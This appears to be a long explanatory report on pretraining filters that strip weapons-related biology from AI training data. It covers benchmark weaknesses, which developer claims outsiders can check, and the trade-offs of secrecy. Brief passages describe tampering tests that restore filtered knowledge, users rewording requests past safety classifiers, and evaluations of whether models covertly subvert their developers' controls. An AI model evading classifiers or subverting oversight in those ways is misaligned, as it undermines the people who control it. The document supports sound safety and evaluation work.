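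The other weakness of WMDP is that a test-taker can guess many of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, higher than both of their filtered models scored. They also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, about as well as the team's own unfiltered model did with the questions. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the benchmark, and the team removed these to make the robust subset.

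The robust subset still contains guessable questions. Llama 3.3's score from the answer options alone corresponds to 696 correct answers. These include all 405 removed questions, so it also got 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% on this subset when they could see the questions, so their actual knowledge may be close to zero. The comparison isn't exact, because a larger model is better at spotting clues and its knowledge of biology may help it infer the missing question from the options.

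If the real floor is above 25%, the relative reductions in the table are too low. With OLMo 2's 26.8% as the floor, the blocklist's effect on the robust subset rises from 42% to 47%, and with Llama 3.3's 33.5%, it rises to 80%. A small model's floor is probably nearer the lower end. Chen and colleagues don't mention removing guessable questions, so the same uncertainty applies to their 33%.

Guessable questions can also exaggerate a filter's effect. Of the 405 questions that the larger models could answer from the options alone, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 297 right and the blocklist model 199. These questions make up less than a third of the benchmark but account for more than half of the fall in the full score. The model may have lost some knowledge, but it may also have become worse at recognizing which answer sounds like real virology, which would lower the score without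 making the model any safer.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models even less knowledgeable by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget papers with deliberately false biology and mixing the results into the annealing phase. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge instead. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the tests.

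The cloze test avoids most of these clues because the model cannot compare the options, but it can fail to detect much of what a model knows. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored eight points higher than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model on the full benchmark (61.04%) but about the same on the cloze test (36.15%). A cloze score at chance is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears.

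## Which claims outsiders could check

The groups that built the filters also produced nearly all the evidence about them. Outsiders can check that evidence by redoing the arithmetic, testing a released model, rerunning a released filter or retraining a model from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and EleutherAI released very different materials, so the available checks vary between studies and often between claims in the same study.

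### Anthropic's claims

Outsiders can directly check Anthropic's experiment only by recomputing the 33% reduction from the published scores. They cannot confirm the scores, or look for losses in useful abilities that the team's five tests might have missed, because Anthropic has not released the two models, the classifier or the corpus.

The ranking of the classifiers is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on synthetic documents that Anthropic hasn't published. The manual review is even harder to check, because an outsider would need the flagged samples, or at least their number and the share that matched the target.

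Outsiders could not check the experiment by questioning Claude, because nothing links the experiment to a Claude product and Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. If Claude gave a poor answer about virology, they could not tell whether it lacked the knowledge, declined to share it, or a separate safeguard blocked the answer.

Other researchers could imitate Anthropic's method by making labelled examples the way it made its test documents, fine-tuning a small classifier on them, filtering a public corpus and training a model on the result. If they used EleutherAI's corpora and its unfiltered model for comparison, they would need to train only the filtered model. Success would make Anthropic's result more plausible, but failure would prove little, because the classifier, corpus and model size would differ from Anthropic's in ways that nobody outside the company could measure.

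### OpenAI's claims

Outsiders have no way to check OpenAI's statements that it reused the GPT-4o filters and halved several biology datasets. They can test the resulting models, though, and cheaply. According to OpenAI, the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory and the larger one on a single 80 GB processor. The difficulty is that a biology score from gpt-oss combines two unknown quantities:

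score = score of an unfiltered twin − effect of the filter

Without a comparison model trained the same way on unfiltered data, a filtered model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge could mean that the filter removed a great deal, or that it did nothing and the model would have known little anyway.

If gpt-oss did badly on a biology test, the cause could be the model's size rather than the filter. The gpt-oss models also do worse than o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The larger gpt-oss model answers 16.8% of them correctly, the smaller one 6.7% and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI expected this, since smaller models know less about the world.

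A high score is just as hard to interpret. The model may have learned the material from documents the filter missed, or worked out the answers by reasoning. It may also have looked them up. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser and ran some of its biology tests with browsing on, though it blocked certain sites and checked for cheating. The filter may also have targeted information more dangerous than what the test covers. In that case, the score would be high even if the filter worked perfectly.

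Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini. OpenAI has not released the version of o4-mini that it trained to stop refusing requests, and nobody else can make one because o4-mini's weights are not public. Outsiders can't exactly reproduce the gpt-oss results either. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model and note that their figures are not strictly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released version. Some of the test questions are also private, including a set that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on practical knowledge that laboratory workers seldom write down. Keeping the questions private keeps the answers out of other models' training data but prevents outsiders from running the test.

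In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to infer the filter's effect from OpenAI's published results. He saw no substantial loss on any biology task. He had hoped that filtering out virology text would greatly lower the model's score on a virology troubleshooting test, but it did not seem to. He guessed that the filter had done very little, but he put the chance of a big effect at roughly 40% and called the filter's effectiveness a big source of uncertainty.

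That much uncertainty is reasonable. The troubleshooting test asks how to fix failed laboratory experiments, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40%. A model that reasons well might reach such a score using ordinary laboratory knowledge, which a CBRN filter should leave in the corpus.

Outsiders can properly test one related claim, although it isn't about the filter. OpenAI writes that on most of its biology evaluations, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download the models it names (DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2) and compare them with gpt-oss on a public test.

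### EleutherAI's claims

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, all with 6.9 billion parameters, and most come with intermediate versions saved during training.

| Group | Models | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 6 | No filter; blocklist alone; the hybrid; ModernBERT in both stages at a threshold of 0.0105; the same at 0.5; ModernBERT in pretraining and the blocklist alone in annealing |
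| Stopped before annealing | 4 | No filter; blocklist alone; ModernBERT at 0.0105; ModernBERT at 0.5 |
| With circuit breaking | 3 | Added to the unfiltered, blocklist and hybrid models |
| With circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 3 | Added to the same three models |
| Trained on false biology | 2 | Two kinds of false text, both added to blocklist-filtered data |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal signals to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. In the table, "ModernBERT" always means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

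The most useful check is to give the unfiltered model and a filtered one the same questions, which is also one of the easiest checks to run. The evaluation code is public, and the team ran the general-knowledge tests with the default settings of a standard open-source tool. Rerunning these tests would resolve small contradictions in the paper, such as the two different LAMBADA scores it reports for the unfiltered model.

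Outsiders can also run new tests. A new set of virology questions would be a fairer test than WMDP-Bio, because WMDP-Bio and the filter draw on the same source papers. Questions on immunology or vaccine research would help measure how much harm the blocklist's false positives do.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. They found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to tamper with than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. They could compare the two cases directly only because they had access to the other group's models.

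Outsiders could also test the claims about tampering. Repeating the harmless further training requires only public Wikipedia text, while the harmful version requires access to the WMDP forget collection. Each of the team's runs took about 17 hours on two processors, so a university laboratory would have enough computing power to repeat them. If even one outsider recovered much more knowledge than the team did, that would weaken the claim of tamper resistance, but failed attempts would not prove the claim, no matter how many there were.

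Outsiders can only partly rerun the filter. They would have to rebuild the blocklist and the classifier, and their version would probably not remove exactly 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They therefore have to trust the team's published share, although it agrees with the team's other figures.

### What retraining would cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that one full training run took 15,632 processor-hours, or about five days on their 128 Nvidia H100 processors. This agrees with their other figures, since a run of 3.14 × 10²² operations at the measured speed of 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes one processor about 15,630 hours.

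An outsider could run a check by training only one filtered and one unfiltered model. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the two would cost about $94,000, compared with the $476,000 computing contract that covered all the pretraining runs. The training software and settings are public, so an outsider could reuse them.

An outsider could spend much less by starting from one of the four models that stopped before annealing and repeating only that phase, which accounts for one-eleventh of a run. This would take about 1,420 processor-hours, or some $4,300 at the same price. It would test the choice of filter in the annealing phase, where the hybrid and the blocklist-only models differ, but not the effect of filtering the first 500 billion tokens.

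The released collection has only one model for each recipe, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. Retraining the unfiltered model would also help to measure this variation, and it is the only part of the experiment that needs nothing the team withheld, because it uses no filter.

Training the larger gpt-oss model took OpenAI about 134 times as many processor-hours as one EleutherAI run. An outsider with enough computing power to repeat it would still lack the data, the filter and most of the training recipe.

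### The claims compared

In the table, "partly" means an outsider would have to rebuild the blocklist or the classifier, and "by imitation" means an outsider could repeat the method only with a different classifier and different data.

| Developer | Claim | Redo the arithmetic | Test a released model | Rerun the filter | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The filter cut the relative WMDP score by 33% | Yes | No | No | By imitation |
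| Anthropic | The prompted classifier had the highest F1 | No | No | By imitation | Not relevant |
| Anthropic | Samples of flagged text matched the target | No | No | No | Not relevant |
| OpenAI | The CBRN filters from GPT-4o screened the data | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Several biology datasets shrank by about half | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss is level with o4-mini in biology despite the smaller datasets | No | gpt-oss only | No | No |
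| EleutherAI | Filtering lowers scores on WMDP-Bio | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| EleutherAI | Filtering does not harm unrelated abilities | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| EleutherAI | Harmless further training does not restore the knowledge | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| EleutherAI | The blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents | Yes | No | Partly | Not relevant |
| EleutherAI | Filtering adds less than 1% to the training compute | Yes | No | Partly | Not relevant |

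A "yes" in the arithmetic column means only that the published figures agree with one another, apart from small discrepancies.

### Outside tests of the Anthropic and EleutherAI results

Few outsiders have used these options. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a test of its filter, and the company did not release enough for outsiders to test it directly.

Few published tests of the EleutherAI models exist outside the original paper. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports new tampering tests on two of the released models, the unfiltered one and the one filtered by the blocklist throughout. No one seems to have published a rerun of the filter or independently retrained the models.

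*Bergson* (2026) presents a software library that traces a model's behaviour to individual pieces of its training data. One of its case studies uses the blocklist-filtered model, the annealing data and the robust subset of WMDP-Bio, but does not test the filter. Removing the 10% of tokens that the library rated most influential raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is evidence that the library works. The study is also probably not independent, since the library appears to come from EleutherAI.

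Experiments on similar filters provide some indirect support. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models further on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model, and compared them with models protected by RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU models, and models trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many.

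Filtering held up better than unlearning in this experiment too, but the advantage for document filtering was much smaller than the tenfold improvement that O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures are not directly comparable because *Deep Ignorance* used circuit breaking as its main point of comparison, covered a different subject, and tested a model almost four times as large. Rathi and Radford also found that the advantage of filtering grew with model size. Still, a document filter may not always be ten times as durable as the alternatives.

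In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) of the Swiss university EPFL also tested filtering on medical knowledge. They too report that filtering is more durable than unlearning applied after pretraining. They also added training steps that push the model away from medical text while it pretrains on the filtered corpus. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Their code is public, so others can check this result more easily than most of those in the table.

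These experiments concern ordinary medicine and smaller models. They make the general approach more credible but don't test any of the three filters.

### Outside tests of gpt-oss

More people have tested gpt-oss because it is popular and easy to run. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model from Meta, includes gpt-oss-120b as a comparison. On the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, gpt-oss scored 86.3%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 83.2%. gpt-oss refused only 0.6% of the biology questions, so refusals hardly affected its score. On the chemistry questions, it scored 73.3%, between Maverick's 76.5% and Qwen3-Coder's 65.9%, with margins of error above four points.

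Guessable questions alone cannot explain gpt-oss's biology score. Even if gpt-oss correctly answered all 405 questions that other models could answer just from the options, it must also have answered about 694 of the other 868 correctly, or 80%. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered about 43% of those 868 correctly.

The score does not show what the filter did, but it does limit how much the filter can have lowered it. An unfiltered twin could not have scored more than 100%, so the filter cost gpt-oss at most 13.7 points on this test. On Anthropic's relative scale, that is a reduction of no more than 18%:

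1 − (86.3 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.18

Models trained on data filtered in *Deep Ignorance* scored 42% to 46% on the same questions. OpenAI's filter therefore had a much smaller effect on WMDP-Bio scores than EleutherAI's, regardless of what an unfiltered gpt-oss would have scored.

The WMDP score of gpt-oss does not show that OpenAI's filter failed. The filter may have targeted only the directly dangerous information that WMDP leaves out, or it may have removed most of the relevant text but left enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens to teach the model the facts. If gpt-oss saw some of the questions in training, its score overstates its knowledge, and the limit applies only to the score.

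Maverick cannot stand in for the missing unfiltered version of gpt-oss, because it differs in size, design and data. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among the developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, so the near-identical scores may come from two filtered models.

### Reviews by the experts OpenAI consulted

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning tests before the release. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

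METR published its own account in October 2025, more than two months after the release. METR made 17 recommendations, so if both documents count the same way, the other two reviewers made five between them. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve or add tests for dangerous capabilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Few questions about how the pretraining filter worked could meet these criteria.

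SecureBio also ran biology tests on a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as capable as possible in the subject. SecureBio does not appear to have published a separate report, so readers depend on OpenAI's two accounts, which differ. Wallace and colleagues write that the model performed about as well as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on average across four automated tests. In the model card, OpenAI puts it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The card also covers longer tasks and manual testing, which may explain the difference, but only SecureBio's own results could confirm this. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because OpenAI has not released that version.

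The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues for 2026, but that does not confirm its claims about filtering, because conference reviewers assess what a paper reports and do not normally inspect a company's filter or training data.

The model card describes the recommendations that OpenAI adopted and the three urgent ones it declined. None of these concerns the pretraining filter. Any advice on the filter would have to be among the other eight, which the card does not describe.

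## Reasons for withholding pipeline details

Outsiders can check few claims about these filters because the developers withheld parts of their pipelines. Neither Chen and colleagues nor OpenAI, in its account of gpt-oss, explains why. They might have withheld details that could help people cause harm, or details that are trade secrets. Each reason is stronger for some details than for others.

### Stated and inferred reasons

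Writing about its safety work in general, Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant because some of the information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The size of the models in the 2025 filtering experiment might fall into the second group, but that is an inference.

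O'Brien and colleagues do give a reason, caution, for withholding the documents that their filter removed.

Critics offer other explanations. Stella Biderman told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this research but avoid revealing details of pretraining to protect their competitive position and because of copyright concerns. She also objected to the excuse, which she associates with OpenAI in particular, that the datasets are too large for anyone to know what they contain. Size is a poor reason to withhold the fraction of documents discarded, since a program that removes documents can also count them.

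### The hazard argument

The case for secrecy on grounds of hazard depends on three premises:

1. The parts of a filter show where hazardous text is, or what it looks like.
2. Someone who wants to cause harm could use those parts to find such text or to get it past the filter.
3. The resulting harm would outweigh the value of outside checks.

The removed documents and the classifier show where hazardous text is. At a threshold of 0.5, the *Deep Ignorance* filter flagged 3.9 million of 410 million web pages, so anyone with the removed set would have about a hundredth as much to search. A classifier is even more useful, because it can be run on text the developer never collected. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist would help much less, since most of the pages it flags are harmless. Written rules for a filter aimed at actual weapons information would be more sensitive, because they would show which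 details experts consider dangerous.

It is unclear how much published pipeline details would help an attacker. The removed web pages and the recipe for building a classifier are already public, and a capable language model can sort documents without special training. A released classifier would mostly save work, but that could matter because good training texts are scarce. In EleutherAI's blog post, O'Brien and colleagues hope that filtering will be enough against "data-scarce actors". A sorted collection of the removed documents would make the data less scarce, which is a good reason to withhold it.

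The risk of evasion is a weaker reason to withhold details. Chatbot users can reword a request until it gets past the classifier that screens conversations, so details of that classifier help them directly. A pretraining filter runs before anyone uses the model. To evade it, someone would have to write hazardous text that avoids the filter's terms, publish it and hope that a developer's crawler collects it, and anyone able to write that text has little need for the model.

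Evasion becomes a serious concern if a developer uses the same classifier or written rules to filter pretraining data and to screen a deployed model's conversations. Anthropic might do this. Chen and colleagues based two of their classifiers on the company's constitutional classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers. If the CBRN constitution in the filtering experiment resembles the one that protects Claude, Anthropic has a good reason not to publish it.

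Whether the harm of publishing a pipeline detail outweighs the value of outside checks depends on the detail. Outside checks find mistakes, and published work helps other developers build better filters. "Having this out in public enables more people to do better," Biderman told Fortune. The danger of releasing a sorted collection of hazardous text may well outweigh these benefits, but that argument does not apply to a percentage or a sample size.

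### The competition argument

The commercial case for secrecy has a similar structure:

1. The composition of a corpus and the methods for processing it give a developer an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy.
2. Describing a CBRN filter would give part of that advantage away.
3. The company's loss would outweigh the public's gain.

The composition of a corpus affects how well a model performs. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on relevant benchmarks after training on FineWeb, a general web corpus, so they switched to its educational subset. Companies also treat such information as valuable. According to the October 2026 Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because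 they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Describing a CBRN filter seems much less likely to give this advantage away. The filter removes text that few customers need, and a rival could not use it to make a model better at code or conversation. The methods are not secret either, since Chen and colleagues named five of them. A good classifier could save a rival the expense of labelling, but the saving would probably be small for a large company, since O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the WMDP datasets and benchmark at over $200,000.

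The competition argument for withholding details is strongest when a filter is very precise. A company that could remove weapons knowledge without weakening its model in biology could sell a better product to scientists, so it might reasonably keep the classifier private. It would probably still want to publish the classifier's error rates, because they would be good advertising.

A developer that wants to prevent misuse shares some of the public's benefit when other developers' filters work well, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available.

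A commenter who had been studying data filtering made a similar point about trade secrets in reply to Ryan Greenblatt's assessment of gpt-oss. The commenter expected that a company could share far more than OpenAI had without giving them away. OpenAI had not indicated how much effort it put into filtering, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the pipeline was. The commenter found this lack of detail understandable but thought it ruled out strong conclusions about the filter.

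O'Brien and colleagues were more critical in EleutherAI's blog post, writing that companies had only "hinted" at data curation. Anthropic addressed part of their complaint in a later post, and evidently did not consider the details it published there to be trade secrets. This supports the commenter's view, at least for those details.

### What each detail would give away

The table applies both arguments to the main details that a developer could publish. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these risks.

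| Detail | Would it help someone find hazardous text? | Would it help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Removed documents | Yes | Somewhat, by showing part of the corpus |
| Working classifier | Yes | Somewhat, by saving labelling work |
| Blocklist or written rules | Somewhat | A little |
| List of data sources | A little | Yes |
| Size of a commercial model | No | Yes |
| Size of an experimental model | No | A little |
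| Discarded fraction | No | A little |
| Overall error rates | No | A little |
| Number of test documents | No | No |

Knowing that a filter removed 0.94% of a corpus doesn't help anyone find the hazardous pages. A competitor could learn slightly more by using the filter's precision and recall to calculate what share of the corpus is hazardous, which gives a rough idea of how much biology and chemistry it contains. OpenAI has already published a similar hint by describing the gpt-oss data as focused on science, mathematics and code. A breakdown of the removed data by source would reveal more, because it would name the sources.

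Developers take a small risk if they report a filter's error rates by subject. From a table showing that the filter misses most documents on one topic, an attacker could learn what to ask the model about. The attacker could find this out anyway by questioning an open-weight model in private, but a company running the model on its own servers might notice the attempts. Reporting a single precision and recall for the whole filter avoids the problem.

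The competition argument applies best to model size, because size indicates how much computing power a company uses. The size of Chen and colleagues' experimental models is less sensitive, though it might still reveal something about how Anthropic tests ideas before a large training run. To avoid revealing this, the team could have repeated the comparison at a size it was willing to publish. OpenAI could not withhold the size of the gpt-oss models, because anyone who downloads them can count their parameters.

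Neither argument explains why Chen and colleagues left out the number of synthetic test documents, the number of flagged samples they read, or the meaning of their ±0.4 margin. They were probably writing an informal blog post and did not think readers would need these details. Anthropic could publish them without revealing anything sensitive.

### Openness on a harmless topic

O'Brien and colleagues could be more open partly because they filtered for proxy knowledge. In the EleutherAI post, they call this knowledge "not unsafe in itself" and add that EleutherAI has "no need to obfuscate" its pretraining methods. The second reason matters too, because a company could filter a harmless topic and still keep its corpus secret.

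Rathi and Radford chose an even safer topic, medicine, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous capabilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Choosing medicine also let them be open about their filtering, since a list of medical terms doesn't need to be kept secret.

Rathi's study was free of the constraints of a commercial corpus, although he lists Anthropic and Stanford as affiliations and had support from the Anthropic Fellows Program. A researcher with company ties can evidently publish a full account of a filter when the topic is harmless and the corpus is public.

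### How the medical filter worked

A token filter can remove a short passage and leave the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford wanted to catch such passages because models can learn from them. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

Two versions of the token filter were tested. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Removal is stricter but leaves gaps in the text.

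The difficult part was labelling individual tokens. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. The labelling took three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the team had 600 medical features.
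2. The team labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than average (by four standard deviations or more).
3. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that produced any response in at least one medical feature, until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to capture a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

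Running this process on a whole corpus would have been too expensive, so the team used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two language models, one that reads the text forwards and one that reads it backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" depends on the text before and after it.

Rathi and Radford disclose most of the details that one or more of the three CBRN accounts omit. They name the corpus, FineWeb-Edu, and the sources of the labelled text, which was about three-quarters academic papers and one-quarter web pages. They trained the classifier on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical, and tested it on 820,000 tokens taken only from web pages. Its F1 score was 0.894, and a document-level classifier scored 0.941. The paper also gives the pretrained models' sizes and the hardware used, and links to a code repository.

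They also report how much text some of their filters removed. In one experiment, they trained models with filtering thresholds set to remove different shares of tokens, from 3% to 50%. Another developer could try the same shares with a different classifier. At every level of medical knowledge they compared, the token filter reduced the models' understanding of biology less than the document filter did.

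This openness also exposes small inconsistencies. In the text, Rathi and Radford write that token filtering reduced the relevance and coherence of models' answers to health questions fourfold and their correctness tenfold. The caption of the accompanying chart gives reductions of threefold and up to twentyfold. The figures may describe different versions of the filter, and the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

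The study also addressed a common worry about filtering, that a model that knows nothing about a subject cannot learn to refuse questions on it. After refusal training, models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

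### The cost of using a proxy

The results of a study of medical text may not carry over to weapons, since dangerous virology is harder to define than medicine and therefore harder to label. Rathi and Radford found that when they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

They found that lowering the threshold, which removes more text, partly makes up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. But it also lowers performance on everything else. For a CBRN filter, the extra losses would be in legitimate biology and chemistry.

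The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but they were also poor at distinguishing fields within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer who filtered all of virology might therefore struggle to teach the model to answer a question about vaccination but refuse one about misuse. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

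Filtering has had stronger effects in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few documents that a filter misses or from examples that a search tool supplies. They call for tests on models above seven billion parameters.

*Deep Ignorance* covers a topic closer to actual weapons information, and its researchers had to withhold more. Researchers can publish more about safer topics, but those results are less useful to a company that wants to remove weapons information. Anthropic's experiment is valuable despite its gaps because it targeted CBRN information directly.

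### Summary figures and small paired models

Developers can disclose part of a pipeline without releasing the sensitive parts. The easiest way is to publish the fraction of documents and tokens discarded, the precision on a random sample of removed documents, and the number of documents behind each figure. Readers would have to trust the figures, but they could check them against one another, as they can with those in *Deep Ignorance*.

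A developer could also run its filter on a public corpus such as DCLM and publish the share it removes. This would reveal nothing about the developer's own data, and it would let readers compare different companies' filters on the same data for the first time.

Measured effects are also worth publishing. O'Brien (2026), lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries in posts on the forum LessWrong that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He cites Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which announced that it had filtered data to limit hacking ability. In his view, Moonshot's own benchmark results looked weak, but the headlines didn't mention this. He could at least question the claim because Moonshot had published results. He had earlier called for "public and fully transparent research" on pretraining, after struggling to reconcile the positive results of the *Deep Ignorance*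 and Anthropic teams with OpenAI's negative ones.

A company could provide stronger evidence about its own filter by training two small models on a public corpus, one filtered and one not, like those in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*. The unfiltered model would add little danger if it had less hazardous knowledge than models that people can already download. EleutherAI's unfiltered model met this condition, scoring about 20 points below Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP-Bio.

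Paired models have two drawbacks. Researchers could in principle learn which subjects a secret filter targeted by comparing the inner workings of the two models, a technique called model diffing. Tests on small models may also underestimate a filter's effect on large ones, if the trend that Rathi and Radford found holds for weapons knowledge.

### Private access for outside evaluators

Developers can also show the details to a trusted outsider, who examines them and publishes their conclusions. This addresses both arguments for secrecy, because neither attackers nor competitors see the details.

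An evaluator with access to a filter could easily estimate its precision by reading a random sample of the documents it removed. A sample of about 1,070 would give the share of harmless ones to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Estimating how much the filter missed is harder. If one in 10,000 of the remaining documents were hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average. The evaluator would have to focus on documents scoring just below the threshold, which requires the classifier's scores as well as the text.

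Earlier reviews of this kind improved the work they examined. METR made 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss fine-tuning tests and reports that OpenAI adopted nine. In one case, a test on laboratory protocols had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

In September 2026, both companies promised much deeper access. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, describes the commitment in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. An evaluator with that access could presumably examine pretraining data and the filters applied to it. The arrangements the companies have announced since then are less clear about whether evaluators can do so.

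Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems in October 2026. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Pretraining data is not among these exclusions, so METR may be able to see it, but Reuters doesn't mention any plan to review the filters. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

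SecureBio, which also tested gpt-oss, would be better placed to judge a CBRN filter. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But Reuters reports that it has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

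OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering evaluators "training and evaluation data" among other internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. As ITPro describes them, none of the four evaluations concerns pretraining filters or CBRN knowledge.

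| Evaluator | Subject of the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, for debugging and alignment |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training |

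Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on post-training evaluations. Apollo Research will receive training data, but for a different purpose. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

Critics consider the programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI responded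 that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

The two arguments for secrecy also apply to private access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, to protect intellectual property, or when sharing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. With a similar right, anyone who reviewed a CBRN filter could tell readers which parts of the pipeline they had not seen.
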